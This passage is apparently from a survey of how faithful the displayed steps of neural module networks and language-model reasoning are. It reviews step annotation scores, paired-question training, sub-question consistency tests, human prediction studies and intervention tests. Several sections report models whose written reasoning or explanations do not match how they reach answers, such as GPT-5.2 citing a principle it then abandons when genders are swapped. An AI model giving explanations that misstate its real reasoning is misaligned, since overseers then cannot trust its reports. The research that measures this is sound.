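This is because find-num takes the weight that find has put on each word and passes it to the numbers associated with that word. Suppose a passage reports touchdowns of 2, 3 and 75 yards, and the label for find-num includes all three numbers. If find puts all its weight on the 75-yard touchdown, find-num has no weight to pass to 2 or 3, and its output won't match the label. The most direct way to correct this is for find to return all three touchdowns, so a label on one module can also correct the module that supplies its input.

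#### The bypass

Removing the extract-answer module, which skips the intermediate steps, improved the step score of the network without program labels from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but lowered its answer F1 by 2.7 points.

When the parser chooses `extract-answer` for a question, `find` and the other displayed modules get no training from that question, and BERT, the underlying language model, learns to do the reasoning internally. Removing `extract-answer` sends every question through the displayed modules. The resulting loss in answer F1 probably comes from DROP questions that require kinds of reasoning for which nobody had designed a module.

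The network with program labels but no number and date labels has the worst steps of the five, at 11.2, although it had more supervision than either network without program labels. The researchers don't discuss this oddity or specify whether the network kept extract-answer. If it did, that might explain part of the gap, but the version that certainly had extract-answer and no program labels still scored better, at 9.5. Evidently, teaching the parser to produce the right program didn't teach the modules to carry it out.

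#### What the 8.4 should be compared with

The researchers also removed find-max-num and the other modules that sort or compare. They write that the step score then "deteriorates significantly to 8.4". Lower scores are better, so 8.4 is a deterioration only from 6.5, the score of the network with number and date labels. It would be an improvement on 11.2, the score of the network listed just above it.

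The intended comparison is almost certainly with 6.5, which implies that the network without sorting modules also had the number and date labels. The table doesn't list those labels for that network. If it was trained without them, the conclusion would reverse, and removing the sorting modules would have made the steps better. Gupta's 2021 dissertation, *Learning to Compositionally Reason over Natural Language*, includes these experiments and repeats the figures and wording.

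Without find-max-num, the program for the longest touchdown shrinks to find[touchdown], so training pushes find to return only the longest touchdown. This expected mechanism supports the comparison with 6.5. In the example Subramanian and colleagues give, find in the network without find-max-num missed a 2-yard touchdown in a passage that also reported touchdowns of 3 and 75 yards. That network's average score was 9.6, compared with 7.6 for the network with all its modules.

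#### Whether the differences could be chance

Subramanian and colleagues report that all the improvements on DROP were statistically significant (p < 0.001) in paired permutation tests, the same shuffling procedure they applied to the photograph networks.

If two networks were equally good, luck would decide which did better on a given question, so swapping their scores on that question shouldn't matter. Suppose there were only ten questions and one network beat the other by the same margin on all of them. There are 1,024 ways to choose which questions to swap. Only two of these, swapping none and swapping all, give a gap as large as the real one, so the p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With hundreds of questions there are too many combinations to list, so the test swaps scores at random instead.

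For photographs, the only published test compares Layer-count with the final version. There is no published test of the smaller differences, such as 0.28 against 0.33. A permutation test also can't measure the effect of luck in training, because it only shuffles the scores of one trained copy of a network, and copies trained from different random starting values can end up with different modules.

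### Teacher guidance on GQA

Later work used more step labels but measured less about the steps. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) supervised modules throughout training on GQA, a dataset of over a million questions about 113,000 photographs. GQA includes programs and labelled objects, which the researchers could use to work out what many of the modules should return.

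The training procedure used the correct outputs for each module in two ways. It sometimes replaced a module's actual output with the correct one before passing it to the next module, so that early errors didn't spoil the later steps. It made this choice at random at every step, and became less likely to use the correct output as training went on. It also compared each module's own output with the correct one and trained on the difference.

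Feeding in correct inputs alone gave 54.8% accuracy, comparing outputs alone gave 59.8%, and doing both gave 63.0%. These figures come from matching each labelled object to its single best-fitting box. Matching it to every box that overlapped enough gave 53.6%, 56.3% and 63.2%. The researchers say correct inputs alone did worst because, when the correct output replaces a module's own, the training signal from the answer can't travel back to that module, so the earliest modules learn little at first.

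The comparison doesn't include a network trained on answers alone, so it can't show how much step labels helped overall. The researchers also checked the steps only by looking at examples. In one, a question about a white skateboard, the network first selected the skateboard. The next step looked for white things and moved to a white building because the skateboard wasn't white.

The researchers present this as a reasoning process that a person can trace. But a filtering module should keep only objects it has received, so it should have output nothing. Scoring against annotations would have counted the building as an error.

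### Training on pairs of questions

Berlot-Attwell points out that both usual remedies have drawbacks. Restricting a module limits what it can learn, and supervising its output requires annotations. In 2021 Gupta and colleagues tried using information that is easier to obtain, namely that two questions about the same passage often share a step.

"What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both need find[field goal], and it should return the same field goals for each. In practice it may not, because the rest of each question leaks into find's input. The researchers therefore added a training penalty for any difference between the two outputs. If p and q are the weights that find puts on the words of the passage for the two questions, then:

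penalty = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), where KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It usually gives a different value in each direction, and adding the two treats the questions alike. The penalty is zero only when the outputs are identical. Here is how it works for a passage with three field goals, with the weight on the longest listed first:

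| find for the "longest" question | find for the "how many" question | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.96 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 |

The penalty detects the collapse in the middle row, where it occurs in one question, but not in the last row, where both questions have the same collapse.

The pairs came from three sources. One was the existing training questions, where the researchers found 7,018 pairs by matching find steps with nearly the same wording. They required the names to match too, so that a search for Jay Feely's field goal wouldn't be paired with one for Janikowski's.

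Templates also generated partner questions for 10,882 training questions. "Who kicked the longest field goal?" might be paired with "What were the field goals?" or with a version asking about the shortest. The new questions didn't need answers, because the penalty only compares the find outputs.

Finally, a question-writing model produced 2,632 more questions, all on passages that weren't about football, because on football passages it tended to write questions like "How many yards was the TD pass?" when the game had several touchdown passes.

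With all three sources, answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5, slightly above the 72.8 of MTMSN, a conventional network without modules. Templates alone reached 72.3, and each of the other two sources alone reached about 71. The researchers trained every version twice and kept the copy that answered validation questions better, so the results don't show how much the steps vary between runs.

The overall step score improved from 46.3 to 13.0. Most modules improved, including find, from 14.3 to 4.4, and filter, from 21.0 to 5.7. The project module, which does the job of relocate, got slightly worse, from 0.9 to 1.4.

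The two papers' overall scores can't be compared directly, because one is probably a sum and the other an average. The 13.0 therefore isn't necessarily worse than the 11.2 of the weakest text network from 2020.

The scores for the find module alone may be comparable. Without labels for module outputs, find scored 13.7 in 2020 and, without pairing, 14.3 in 2021, on the same set of annotations. If they are comparable, pairing improved find more than the number and date labels did, which lowered its score only to 7.6. But even this comparison is only a rough one, because the 2021 network was trained on a selected part of DROP in which every question had a program.

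### A shared mistake

Gupta and colleagues then looked at which pairs were responsible for the effect. They trained on only three types of question, which asked for the largest of something, the smallest, or how many there were, and used template partners for some or all of the types.

| Question types with partners | Step score | Answer F1, largest and smallest | Answer F1, counts |
|---|---|---|---|
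| None | 110.4 | 82.1 | 36.2 |
| Largest and smallest | 56.5 | 85.5 | 39.7 |
| Largest and counts | 99.2 | 81.4 | 43.0 |
| All three | 25.9 | 85.4 | 58.8 |

Without pairing, find had collapsed onto the largest or smallest event, so the network answered questions about those well and did poorly on counts.

Pairing only the largest and count questions barely improved the steps. The researchers attribute this to the network making the same mistake on both questions in a pair, which satisfied the penalty. For "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and its partner "What were the field goals?", the find module could return just the longest field goal both times. The outputs would be identical, so the penalty would be zero. The training data has no answer for the partner question, so the error couldn't be detected by checking that answer.

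Including questions about the smallest value makes this mistake much harder for the model to keep making. If `find` selects only the longest field goal for "What were the field goals?", the model can't match that output on the paired question about the shortest and also answer it correctly.

When only questions about the longest and shortest field goals are paired, without count questions, the find module could return just those two field goals and omit the ones in between. This would satisfy the penalty and answer both types of question correctly, which may be why the step score fell only to 56.5 and counting hardly improved. When all three types were paired, find had to return the longest, the shortest and the right number of field goals. The step score fell to 25.9, and F1 on count questions rose by more than 22 points.

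The two partial pairings also show that answer accuracy is a poor guide to how faithful the steps are. The network with largest and count pairs answered count questions better than the one with largest and smallest pairs (43.0 against 39.7), but its steps were much less faithful.

### Do better steps help with new kinds of question?

The evidence is mixed on whether networks with better step scores generalize better to new kinds of question. Modules are attractive partly because a network should be able to answer such questions by rearranging operations it has already learned. Better step scores should help with this, because a module that does its own job correctly ought to keep working in a new program.

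Subramanian and colleagues tried three ways of dividing up NLVR2 so that the test programs differed from the training programs:

- Training programs had at most seven modules, and test programs had more.
- Training programs had at most one filter, and test programs had at least two.
- Training programs never combined filter with with-relation, and test programs always did.

The researchers compared Layer-count, Sum-count and the final Graph-count version with both changes. The versions with better steps didn't generalize better, and Layer-count, which had the worst steps, tended to do best. They published no figures for these tests, so it's hard to know how large the differences were. Layer-count likely did well because it can get information directly from the visual features, and this route may keep working when the program around it changes.

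Berlot-Attwell reviews a separate case that supports the same conclusion. Bahdanau and colleagues trained module networks on computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes and tested them on new combinations of familiar operations. Given gold programs, one network still failed to generalize, but another, Vector-NMN, answered nearly all the new questions except those in one family.

Yet Vector-NMN's modules pass each other plain vectors, which people can't read as they can a set of boxes, and every module receives the image's features. Berlot-Attwell stresses that the two networks differ in several ways, so the reason for Vector-NMN's success is unclear. Still, its success shows that a network can generalize well without readable steps.

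On DROP the results were the opposite. Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on questions that need a maximum or a greater-than comparison, then tested it on ones that need a minimum or a less-than comparison. The network used gold programs throughout. Its answer F1 was 32.3 without labels for module outputs and 78.3 with them. Gupta concludes in the dissertation that modules which learn their intended functions generalize better to new programs.

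A collapsed find module would produce this kind of failure. Suppose that training on questions about the longest touchdown leads find[touchdown] to return only the 75-yard one. The program then gives the right answer with find-max-num, but it also gives 75 with find-min-num, because find passed on no shorter touchdown. A find module that returns all three touchdowns works in both programs.

Paired training also helped with unfamiliar programs. Gupta and colleagues measured answer F1 on two groups of questions held out from training. The arithmetic group requires addition or subtraction in more complicated programs than those in training, such as finding the difference between the highest and lowest amounts of arsenic in a passage. The Filter-Argmax group requires finding the largest or smallest value after filtering, as in "Who scored the shortest touchdown in the first half?"

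| Held-out questions | Ordinary training | Paired training | MTMSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, network's own programs | 29.5 | 47.2 | 44.1 |
| Arithmetic, gold programs | 42.1 | 54.7 | |
| Filter-Argmax, network's own programs | 55.6 | 62.3 | 59.3 |
| Filter-Argmax, gold programs | 59.7 | 71.5 | |

The benefit was much larger on new programs than on familiar ones. In the Filter-Argmax experiment, pairing added 0.5 points on validation questions of familiar types, but 6.7 points on the held-out questions, or 11.8 with gold programs. Gold programs helped both module networks, so some of their remaining errors came from the parser.

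The held-out sets are small, and the researchers caution that noise could explain the paired network's lead over MTMSN when it uses its own programs (p = 0.5). Its lead with gold programs is better supported (p = 0.05), but there the network receives a correct translation of each question, and MTMSN gets no such help. The researchers give no p-values comparing paired with ordinary training on these sets.

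In all the DROP experiments the training changed along with the step score. The number and date labels may have improved generalization by teaching find-num more about numbers, whether or not the other steps became more correct. Pairing also trains the network on thousands of additional questions. Neither team reports step scores for the held-out questions, so it isn't clear that the questions with better answers were the ones with better steps. A cleaner test would train many copies of one network identically except for their random starting values, and check whether the copies with better steps also do better on new programs.

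## Tests without annotated steps: agreement, sub-questions and human prediction

Step scores depend on annotators and leave out the model's answer. An investigator can check the displayed steps against the answer without annotators by taking the outputs the model displayed, carrying out the program's remaining operations exactly, and comparing the result with the model's answer.

Suppose the statement is "All the dogs are black", and find displays two dogs but filter displays one. The steps imply False, so an answer of True disagrees with them. The investigator can see this without knowing which boxes really contain dogs.

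The check covers only what comes after the last step that requires looking at the picture. Counting boxes, comparing numbers and picking the largest follow exact rules, but no rule decides which dogs are black. An investigator can still compare some of the earlier steps with each other. A filter step should return only boxes it received, so an investigator could detect the failure in the GQA network that moved from a skateboard to a white building without using any annotations.

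### Right and wrong steps, right and wrong answers

If gold outputs are available, the investigator can also sort examples by whether the steps and the answer are right. The table assumes that the program correctly translates the question.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Every step right** | The steps agree with the answer. The model may have used them, or may have reached the same answer another way. | The steps disagree with the answer. The fault lies after the last displayed step, or the answer came from elsewhere. |
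| **Some step wrong** | If the steps still imply the right answer, the errors cancelled out. If they don't, the answer has another source. | If the steps imply the same wrong answer, they may have caused it. If they don't, repairing them may not help. |

Correct steps in a correct program always imply the right answer, so finishing the program by rule is useful only in the bottom row, where the steps are wrong. For example, find[safety pin] might select a paper clip and miss the only safety pin. The count of one would still be right, so the wrong steps do lead to the answer.

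Current language models, which write out their steps in words, can show both mismatches. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on maths problems paired with worked solutions to unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid solution, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines the opposite case in models under pressure to change their answers. A second language model read the written reasoning, without the question or the correct answer, and reported which option the reasoning supported. When Qwen3-32B first changed its answer under pressure, its reasoning still supported the correct option about half the time on most of the question sets.

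That method relies on the second model reading the reasoning accurately. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) avoids this by applying one fixed extraction rule to both the reasoning and the final answer.

When there are few possible answers, the steps and the answer can agree often even if the model ignores the steps. Suppose the answers are True or False, and the steps imply the right one 90% of the time. Suppose also that the model ignores the steps and uses an unrelated method that is right 90% of the time. The steps and the answer will still match on 82% of examples, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. The investigator needs to compare the observed rate with this figure, not with zero or 50%.

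### When the steps have to agree

In some networks, agreement is automatic. Only five of the 24 modules in Subramanian and colleagues' photograph network contain learned parameters. The others, including the equal module, are fixed formulas. In the Sum-count version, the count is the sum of the displayed probabilities. Anyone who adds the same probabilities and applies the same formulas will get the model's answer, even if the find module has selected lampposts instead of dogs.

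Such a network's answer can appear to contradict its steps if the display leaves something out. Suppose the display includes only boxes with a probability above 0.5, and the find module gives three boxes 0.4 each. A person sees no dogs, but the probabilities sum to a count of 1.2, so the model will probably answer that there is a dog. An investigator should therefore use the probabilities of all the boxes.

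The check is informative when a learned module produces the answer from the displayed steps. Layer-count, for example, receives the boxes' visual features as well as find's probabilities. It correctly counted three objects even though find had returned meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes. Unless those probabilities happened to add up to three, the check would fail and reveal that the answer also depended on the visual features. Passing would be weaker evidence, because Layer-count might have identified the same three objects independently of find.

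Subramanian and colleagues scored the steps and the answers separately and didn't publish an agreement rate for any of their networks.

### Turning steps into questions

Many question-answering models don't display module outputs, but researchers can still test them by turning the intermediate steps into separate questions. For example, a model that correctly identifies an elephant to the right of the white bird should also answer that there is a bird.

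Hudson and Manning (2019) introduced an early version of this test with the GQA dataset. For each question a model answered correctly, they found others whose answers followed from that answer. For instance, if there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, the plate is to the right of the apple. They measured the model's accuracy on each set of entailed questions, then averaged it over the questions the model had answered correctly.

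People scored 98.4% on this consistency measure, and the best model, MAC, scored 81.6%. MAC has no separate modules, but it attends to different parts of the question and picture over several steps. A network that never saw the pictures scored 68.7%, so a model can achieve much of the possible score without using the picture.

In *Maintaining Reasoning Consistency in Compositional Visual Question Answering*, Jing, Jia and colleagues (2022) objected that many entailed questions don't test the reasoning. Some only rephrase the original question. One question had 27 entailed questions, most of them similar or identical, while another had one.

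They built a replacement called GQA-Sub. GQA supplies a program for each question and, for each picture, a scene graph that lists the objects, their attributes and their relations. They used these to work out which facts a question presupposes. In their example, the question is which animal is watching the black television above the DVD player. A reader can tell from the question alone that there is a DVD player with a black television above it, but needs the picture to learn that the animal is a cat.

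The researchers confirmed the assumed facts in the scene graph and arranged them in order, starting with the DVD player, because the question uses it to identify the television. Handwritten templates then turned the facts into sub-questions about whether an object exists, how two objects are related, or what attribute an object has. The example produced four:

- Is there a DVD player?
- Is the black television above or under the DVD player?
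- Is there a black television above the DVD player?
- What color is the television above the DVD player?

They added false alternatives so that some answers would be "no", and sampled the results to make the answers harder to guess from the wording. This left 351,272 sub-questions for training and 45,043 for validation. The sub-questions cover only what the full question assumes, so none of them is about what the animal is doing, which the model has to determine.

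The consistency score, RC(k), uses only full questions with at least k sub-questions:

RC(k) = questions where the full answer and every sub-answer are right ÷ questions where the full answer is right

If a model correctly answers 100 such questions and gets every sub-question right for 44 of them, its score is 44%. Here are the main results, in percent. LCGN is another network without modules, and MMN is a modular one.

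| Model | Full questions | Sub-questions | RC(1) | RC(2) | RC(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 43.9 | 41.2 | 31.6 | 18.8 | 7.3 |
| MAC | 62.1 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| LCGN | 64.2 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 44.3 | 35.1 |
| MMN | 65.1 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 44.0 | 34.0 |
| MMN, also trained on sub-questions | 65.7 | 74.6 | 69.6 | 58.0 | 48.2 |
| The researchers' own model | 66.3 | 76.0 | 71.5 | 61.9 | 52.8 |

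The three standard models got at least one sub-question wrong for about 40% of the full questions they answered correctly. Having modules made little difference.

The scores drop steeply as k rises, but most of this drop would occur even if the model's errors were unrelated to each other. MMN answered 64.5% of sub-questions correctly, so with unrelated errors it would get two in a row right 42% of the time and three in a row 27% of the time. Its actual scores of 44% and 34% are somewhat higher, so its correct answers occur together a little more often than they would by chance.

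Training MMN on sub-questions raised RC(1) by almost 11 points but accuracy on full questions by only 0.6. The researchers' own model follows the same pattern. Its basic version had an RC(1) of 57.1%, extra training on sub-questions raised this to 70.3%, and the rest of their method added only 1.2 points. If these networks had been using the facts tested by the sub-questions to answer the full questions, getting those facts right much more often should have raised accuracy on the full questions more. Their lower RC(1) before this training may only reflect a lack of practice with short questions.

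#### Text and video

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, ran a similar test on text. They used questions from HotpotQA that require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. A program split each question into two sub-questions, and annotators checked 1,000 of these splits.

A model correctly answered 1999 when asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. But when asked which film that was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

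Three leading models of the time failed at least one sub-question in between 49.8% and 60.4% of the questions they answered correctly. These rates are based on exact matches, so "1986 to 2013" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "from 1986 to 2013". Under the researchers' more lenient rule, the rates work out to 38% to 49%.

In over half of the failures under exact matching, the model missed the first sub-question but got the second right, which suggests it took a shortcut. Tang and colleagues noticed that words from the second sub-question often appear near the answer in the passage, so a model can find "1999" by looking near "Guns N' Roses" without identifying the film.

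These tests require the sub-answers to be right. In *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering*, Gandhi, Gul and colleagues (2022) also checked whether a model's answers were consistent with each other, right or wrong. They split 2.3 million questions about videos into graphs averaging 11.5 sub-questions and applied logical rules to the answers. For instance, a model that answers yes to "Is the person touching a dish?" should also answer yes when asked whether the person is touching something.

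This internal consistency had a weak negative correlation with accuracy in all three models they tested. They suggest that the model with the strongest negative correlation often got a simple question wrong and carried the error through to the harder ones. Such a model scores low on accuracy, but its wrong sub-answers may explain fairly well why its final answer is wrong.

### A sub-question runs the model again

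None of these tests is a complete check on a displayed step. For example, asking a sub-question starts a new run of the model, which may not contain the step that occurred in the original run.

In the llama example, find[llamas] selected nothing, apparently because the word "eating" had leaked into its input. If the same model were asked only whether there were any llamas, "eating" would not be in the question, and find might select them correctly. The model would then pass the sub-question even though the step in the original run was wrong. It could also fail a sub-question after a correct step, perhaps because few training questions were that short.

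Sub-question tests therefore measure whether a model's answers are coherent across runs, and a model can also pass them by making the same mistake in both runs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make a broader version of this criticism in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that existing tests of language models' explanations use only outputs, and so measure whether those outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the explanation matches the model's internal process.

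Some training methods try to connect how a model answers a sub-question with how it answers the main question. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, collected 238,000 questions about what is visible in a picture and linked them to harder questions, such as whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. They trained a model to attend to the same parts of the picture for both kinds of question, which improved consistency by about 5%.

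Jing and colleagues' model works in rounds, and during training it had to answer the sub-questions from its intermediate state partway through the full question. This at least tests information that was present in the original run, but the model could hold that information and still not use it for the final answer.

### Can people predict the model from its steps?

Another approach is to show people the steps. If the steps accurately describe how the model works, reading them should make people better at predicting what it will do.

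Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) noted in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* that earlier papers had called module networks interpretable without testing this on people. They ran such a test on their own network, Stack-NMN, which runs every module at each step and takes a weighted average of the outputs. Training can adjust the weights gradually, so the network can learn which modules to use without gold programs.

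The study compared MAC with two versions of the modular model, one trained with gold programs and one without. The questions came from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

For the clarity test, the researchers showed crowd workers 200 examples from each model, with the final answer and the parts of the picture and question that received attention at each step. The workers rated how clearly they understood what the model was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). For the prediction test, the researchers hid the answer and asked workers to judge from the steps whether it was correct. They chose 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers for each model, so guessing would be right half the time.

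| Model | Clarity | Correct predictions | 95% interval | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, gold programs | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, no gold programs | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% | 98.9% |

People's prediction accuracy exceeds 50% only for the version without gold programs. They were least accurate at predicting the model they rated clearest, although this ordering is uncertain. The two versions of Stack-NMN differ by 8 points, and with 200 judgments each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

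Even 62.5% accuracy would not be much use in practice, because the model gets far fewer than half of questions wrong. The version without gold programs gets about 70 of every 1,000 wrong. If people recognized successes and failures equally well, they would correctly flag 44 of those 70 but would also flag 349 right answers, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

#### Why gold programs might have hurt

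Hu and colleagues suspect that the version trained with gold programs overfitted to them. It may have learned to produce programs that look intuitive but don't reflect how it solves the problem, while the other version could use whatever program helped it answer.

Stack-NMN runs the program it displays, which is a problem for this explanation. It displays only the module with the highest weight at each step. With gold programs, that module had over 99.99% of the weight on average, compared with about 98% without them. When the researchers ran only the top module at each step, accuracy fell less in the version with gold programs. So the displayed program was closer to what the network ran in the version that people found harder to predict.

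Their explanation could still be right if the modules in that version weren't doing what their names suggest, but they didn't test this. The two versions also failed on different questions. The more accurate one had half as many failures to sample from, and these may have been subtler mistakes, hard to spot in any display.

#### What people can predict without the steps

The study also had no group that made predictions without seeing the steps. The 50% baseline is right only if people can't predict the model's errors from the question and picture alone, but they might reasonably guess that the model is more likely to fail on long questions about crowded scenes.

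*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested people with and without a visual question-answering model's attention maps. Their predictions of whether the model would answer correctly were right 57.18% of the time without the maps and 56.87% of the time with them. The models and questions were different, but the figure without maps is about the same as the two weaker results for CLEVR, which may reflect what people can guess with no explanation.

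Other studies of visual question answering disagree about whether explanations help:

- Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, found that explanations gave no further help to people who had already learned a model's habits from immediate feedback on their guesses. The maps did contain relevant information. A small network predicted the model's failures with 65% accuracy from the question and picture, and with 73% accuracy from the question and the maps.
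- Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, found that explanations did improve people's predictions, especially when the model was wrong. Their explanations combined several formats, so they may have given people more to work with than maps alone.

#### Written explanations

Recent studies give people the harder task of predicting how a language model will answer a related question. This better tests whether they understand the model, because they may be able to judge a single answer just by noticing that a step looks wrong.

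Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw the model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance given 700 predictions in each condition. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

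In some cases the explanation made participants' predictions worse. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's next answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report larger benefits, but their predictors were language models. They tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

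gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the explanation removes 8 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 27%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also raised accuracy more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations carry information about the model that wrote them and aren't just sensible remarks about the case.

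Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Explanations may help people less than they helped these predictors. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved the accuracy of language-model judges by about 15 to 30 points, compared with 2 points for people. Those judges agreed with the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time. An explanation can also predict behaviour without describing its cause, if the stated reason usually accompanies the real one.

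#### Clear to read, hard to interpret

People can give higher clarity ratings to text that is further from the model's own working. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated how well they understood the reasoning of the language model DeepSeek-R1. Its original reasoning text averaged 3.46, compared with 4.55 for summaries of that text and 4.27 for explanations written afterwards.

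Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which written steps mattered. They deleted one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and recorded whether a later sentence changed in meaning. Then they showed 80 participants the reasoning and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced the later one. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On questions where at least half the participants agreed, their shared answer was right 40% of the time.

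The task may be harder than following an argument. In one example, the influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting it changes what the model writes next, but it contributes nothing to the arithmetic, so a sensible reader would probably overlook it.

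## Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

To find out whether a model's answer came from its steps, an investigator has to change a step during a run and watch the answer. Scoring the steps or turning them into questions can't show this. Module networks suit this test because each step is a set of numbers that one module passes to the next, and the program specifies what should follow from those numbers.

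### Running the test

1. Run the model on an example and record every module's output and the answer.
2. Replace one module's output with a different one.
3. Run the modules that come after it again, leaving everything else as it was.
4. Work out which answer the program now implies, and compare it with the model's new answer.

Suppose a photograph shows three dogs, two black and one brown, and the sentence is "All the dogs are black". The find module returns three dogs, filter keeps two, and the model answers False. The investigator then sets the brown dog's probability to 0 in find's output, leaving only the black dogs. The filter module runs again and should keep both dogs, so the two counts match and the program implies True. If the model still answers False, its answer came at least partly from something other than find's output.

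The program runs find[dogs] twice, once for each count. Changing only the copy that feeds filter would leave the counts at three and two, so the implied answer would still be False. The investigator therefore has to change the copy used for the first count, or both copies.

The score is a simple fraction:

dependence score = interventions after which the model gives the implied answer ÷ all interventions

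This test needs a baseline, because a model that ignores its steps never changes its answer. If 40 of 100 interventions imply the same answer as before, that model scores 40%. The investigator should score the other 60 separately and use the 40 as controls. For example, removing a black dog from find's output leaves two dogs, one of them black, so the answer should stay False. If it switches to True, the replacement itself has probably disrupted the model. The investigator should also use only runs in which the steps and the answer agreed at the start. Otherwise the model may already be giving the answer that the change implies.

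Recording only the final answer can also mislead. The equal module spreads each count over neighbouring whole numbers, so two matching counts don't make True certain. With an invented standard deviation of 0.5, changing the counts from three and two to two and two raises the probability of True from 0.22 to 0.52. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the probability would reach only 0.43, and the model would still answer False even though its calculation had followed the change exactly.

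After a change to find's output, the filter module still has to pick out the black dogs, so the implied answer depends on someone's view of what filter should return. Replacing filter's output avoids this, because only counting and comparing remain. For their test of language models, Somov and colleagues likewise chose tasks in which a fixed rule computes the decision from the checklist or rubric, so every edit implies exactly one answer.

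Subramanian and colleagues report no intervention test, and nobody appears to have published one for a module network on NLVR2 or DROP. For some versions, the design would largely determine the result of such a test. With Sum-count, for example, removing a box from find's output must lower the count. The result is much less certain for Layer-count, which also receives the boxes' visual features.

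### Leakage before and after the step

Information can leak into the `find` module before it produces its output, or it can bypass that output and reach the answer. The intervention test detects only information that bypasses the output.

Leakage into find occurs before find runs, through the word vectors. The vector for "dogs" may carry information about "black", and find may then return only the black dogs. The answer can still depend entirely on this output. If the investigator adds the brown dog to it, the answer changes as the program implies, and the model passes the test despite the leakage.

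The investigator therefore still needs to measure step correctness. They can also test directly for upstream leakage by keeping the same photograph and changing the rest of the sentence. For example, the step find[dogs] should return the same boxes for "All the dogs are black" and "All the dogs are asleep". If it doesn't, the other words are affecting it.

Downstream leakage bypasses find's output. In Layer-count, setting the brown dog's probability to 0 removes its vector from the weighted sum. But LXMERT computes every box's vector in the context of the other boxes and the sentence, so the vectors for the two black dogs may still contain information about the brown one. The learned layers inside Layer-count could use that information to keep the count at three. The answer would then stay False, and the test would reveal the leak.

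### What the decimals can carry

Information can also leak more subtly, through the displayed step itself. Suppose the find module gives the two black dogs 0.95 each and the brown dog 0.60. All three are above the 0.5 threshold, so the display correctly shows three dogs and the step gets a perfect score. But a later module could use the gap between 0.95 and 0.60 to tell the black dogs from the brown one, and the display would not show this.

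The investigator rounds every probability to 0 or 1 before the next module runs. If many answers change, they depended on more than the displayed selection. Rounding would also reveal when a Sum-count network's count comes only from improbable boxes, because the count would drop to zero.

Text modules need a different version of the check. If the find module puts weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 on three touchdowns, rounding turns all of them into 0. The investigator could instead give each selected touchdown a third of the weight, which keeps the selection but removes the differences in weight.

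The measurements of this effect come from concept bottleneck models, which are related to module networks but simpler. A concept bottleneck model predicts a fixed list of human-chosen concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the answer from them. It has no program, and its training data normally includes labels for the concepts.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a case where the concepts should have been useless. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They trained the concept predictor first, without reference to the task, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from its probabilities. The second network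 was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A seven and a six are both "not a four", but the predictor gives them different probabilities of being a four, and those differences carry information about the digit.

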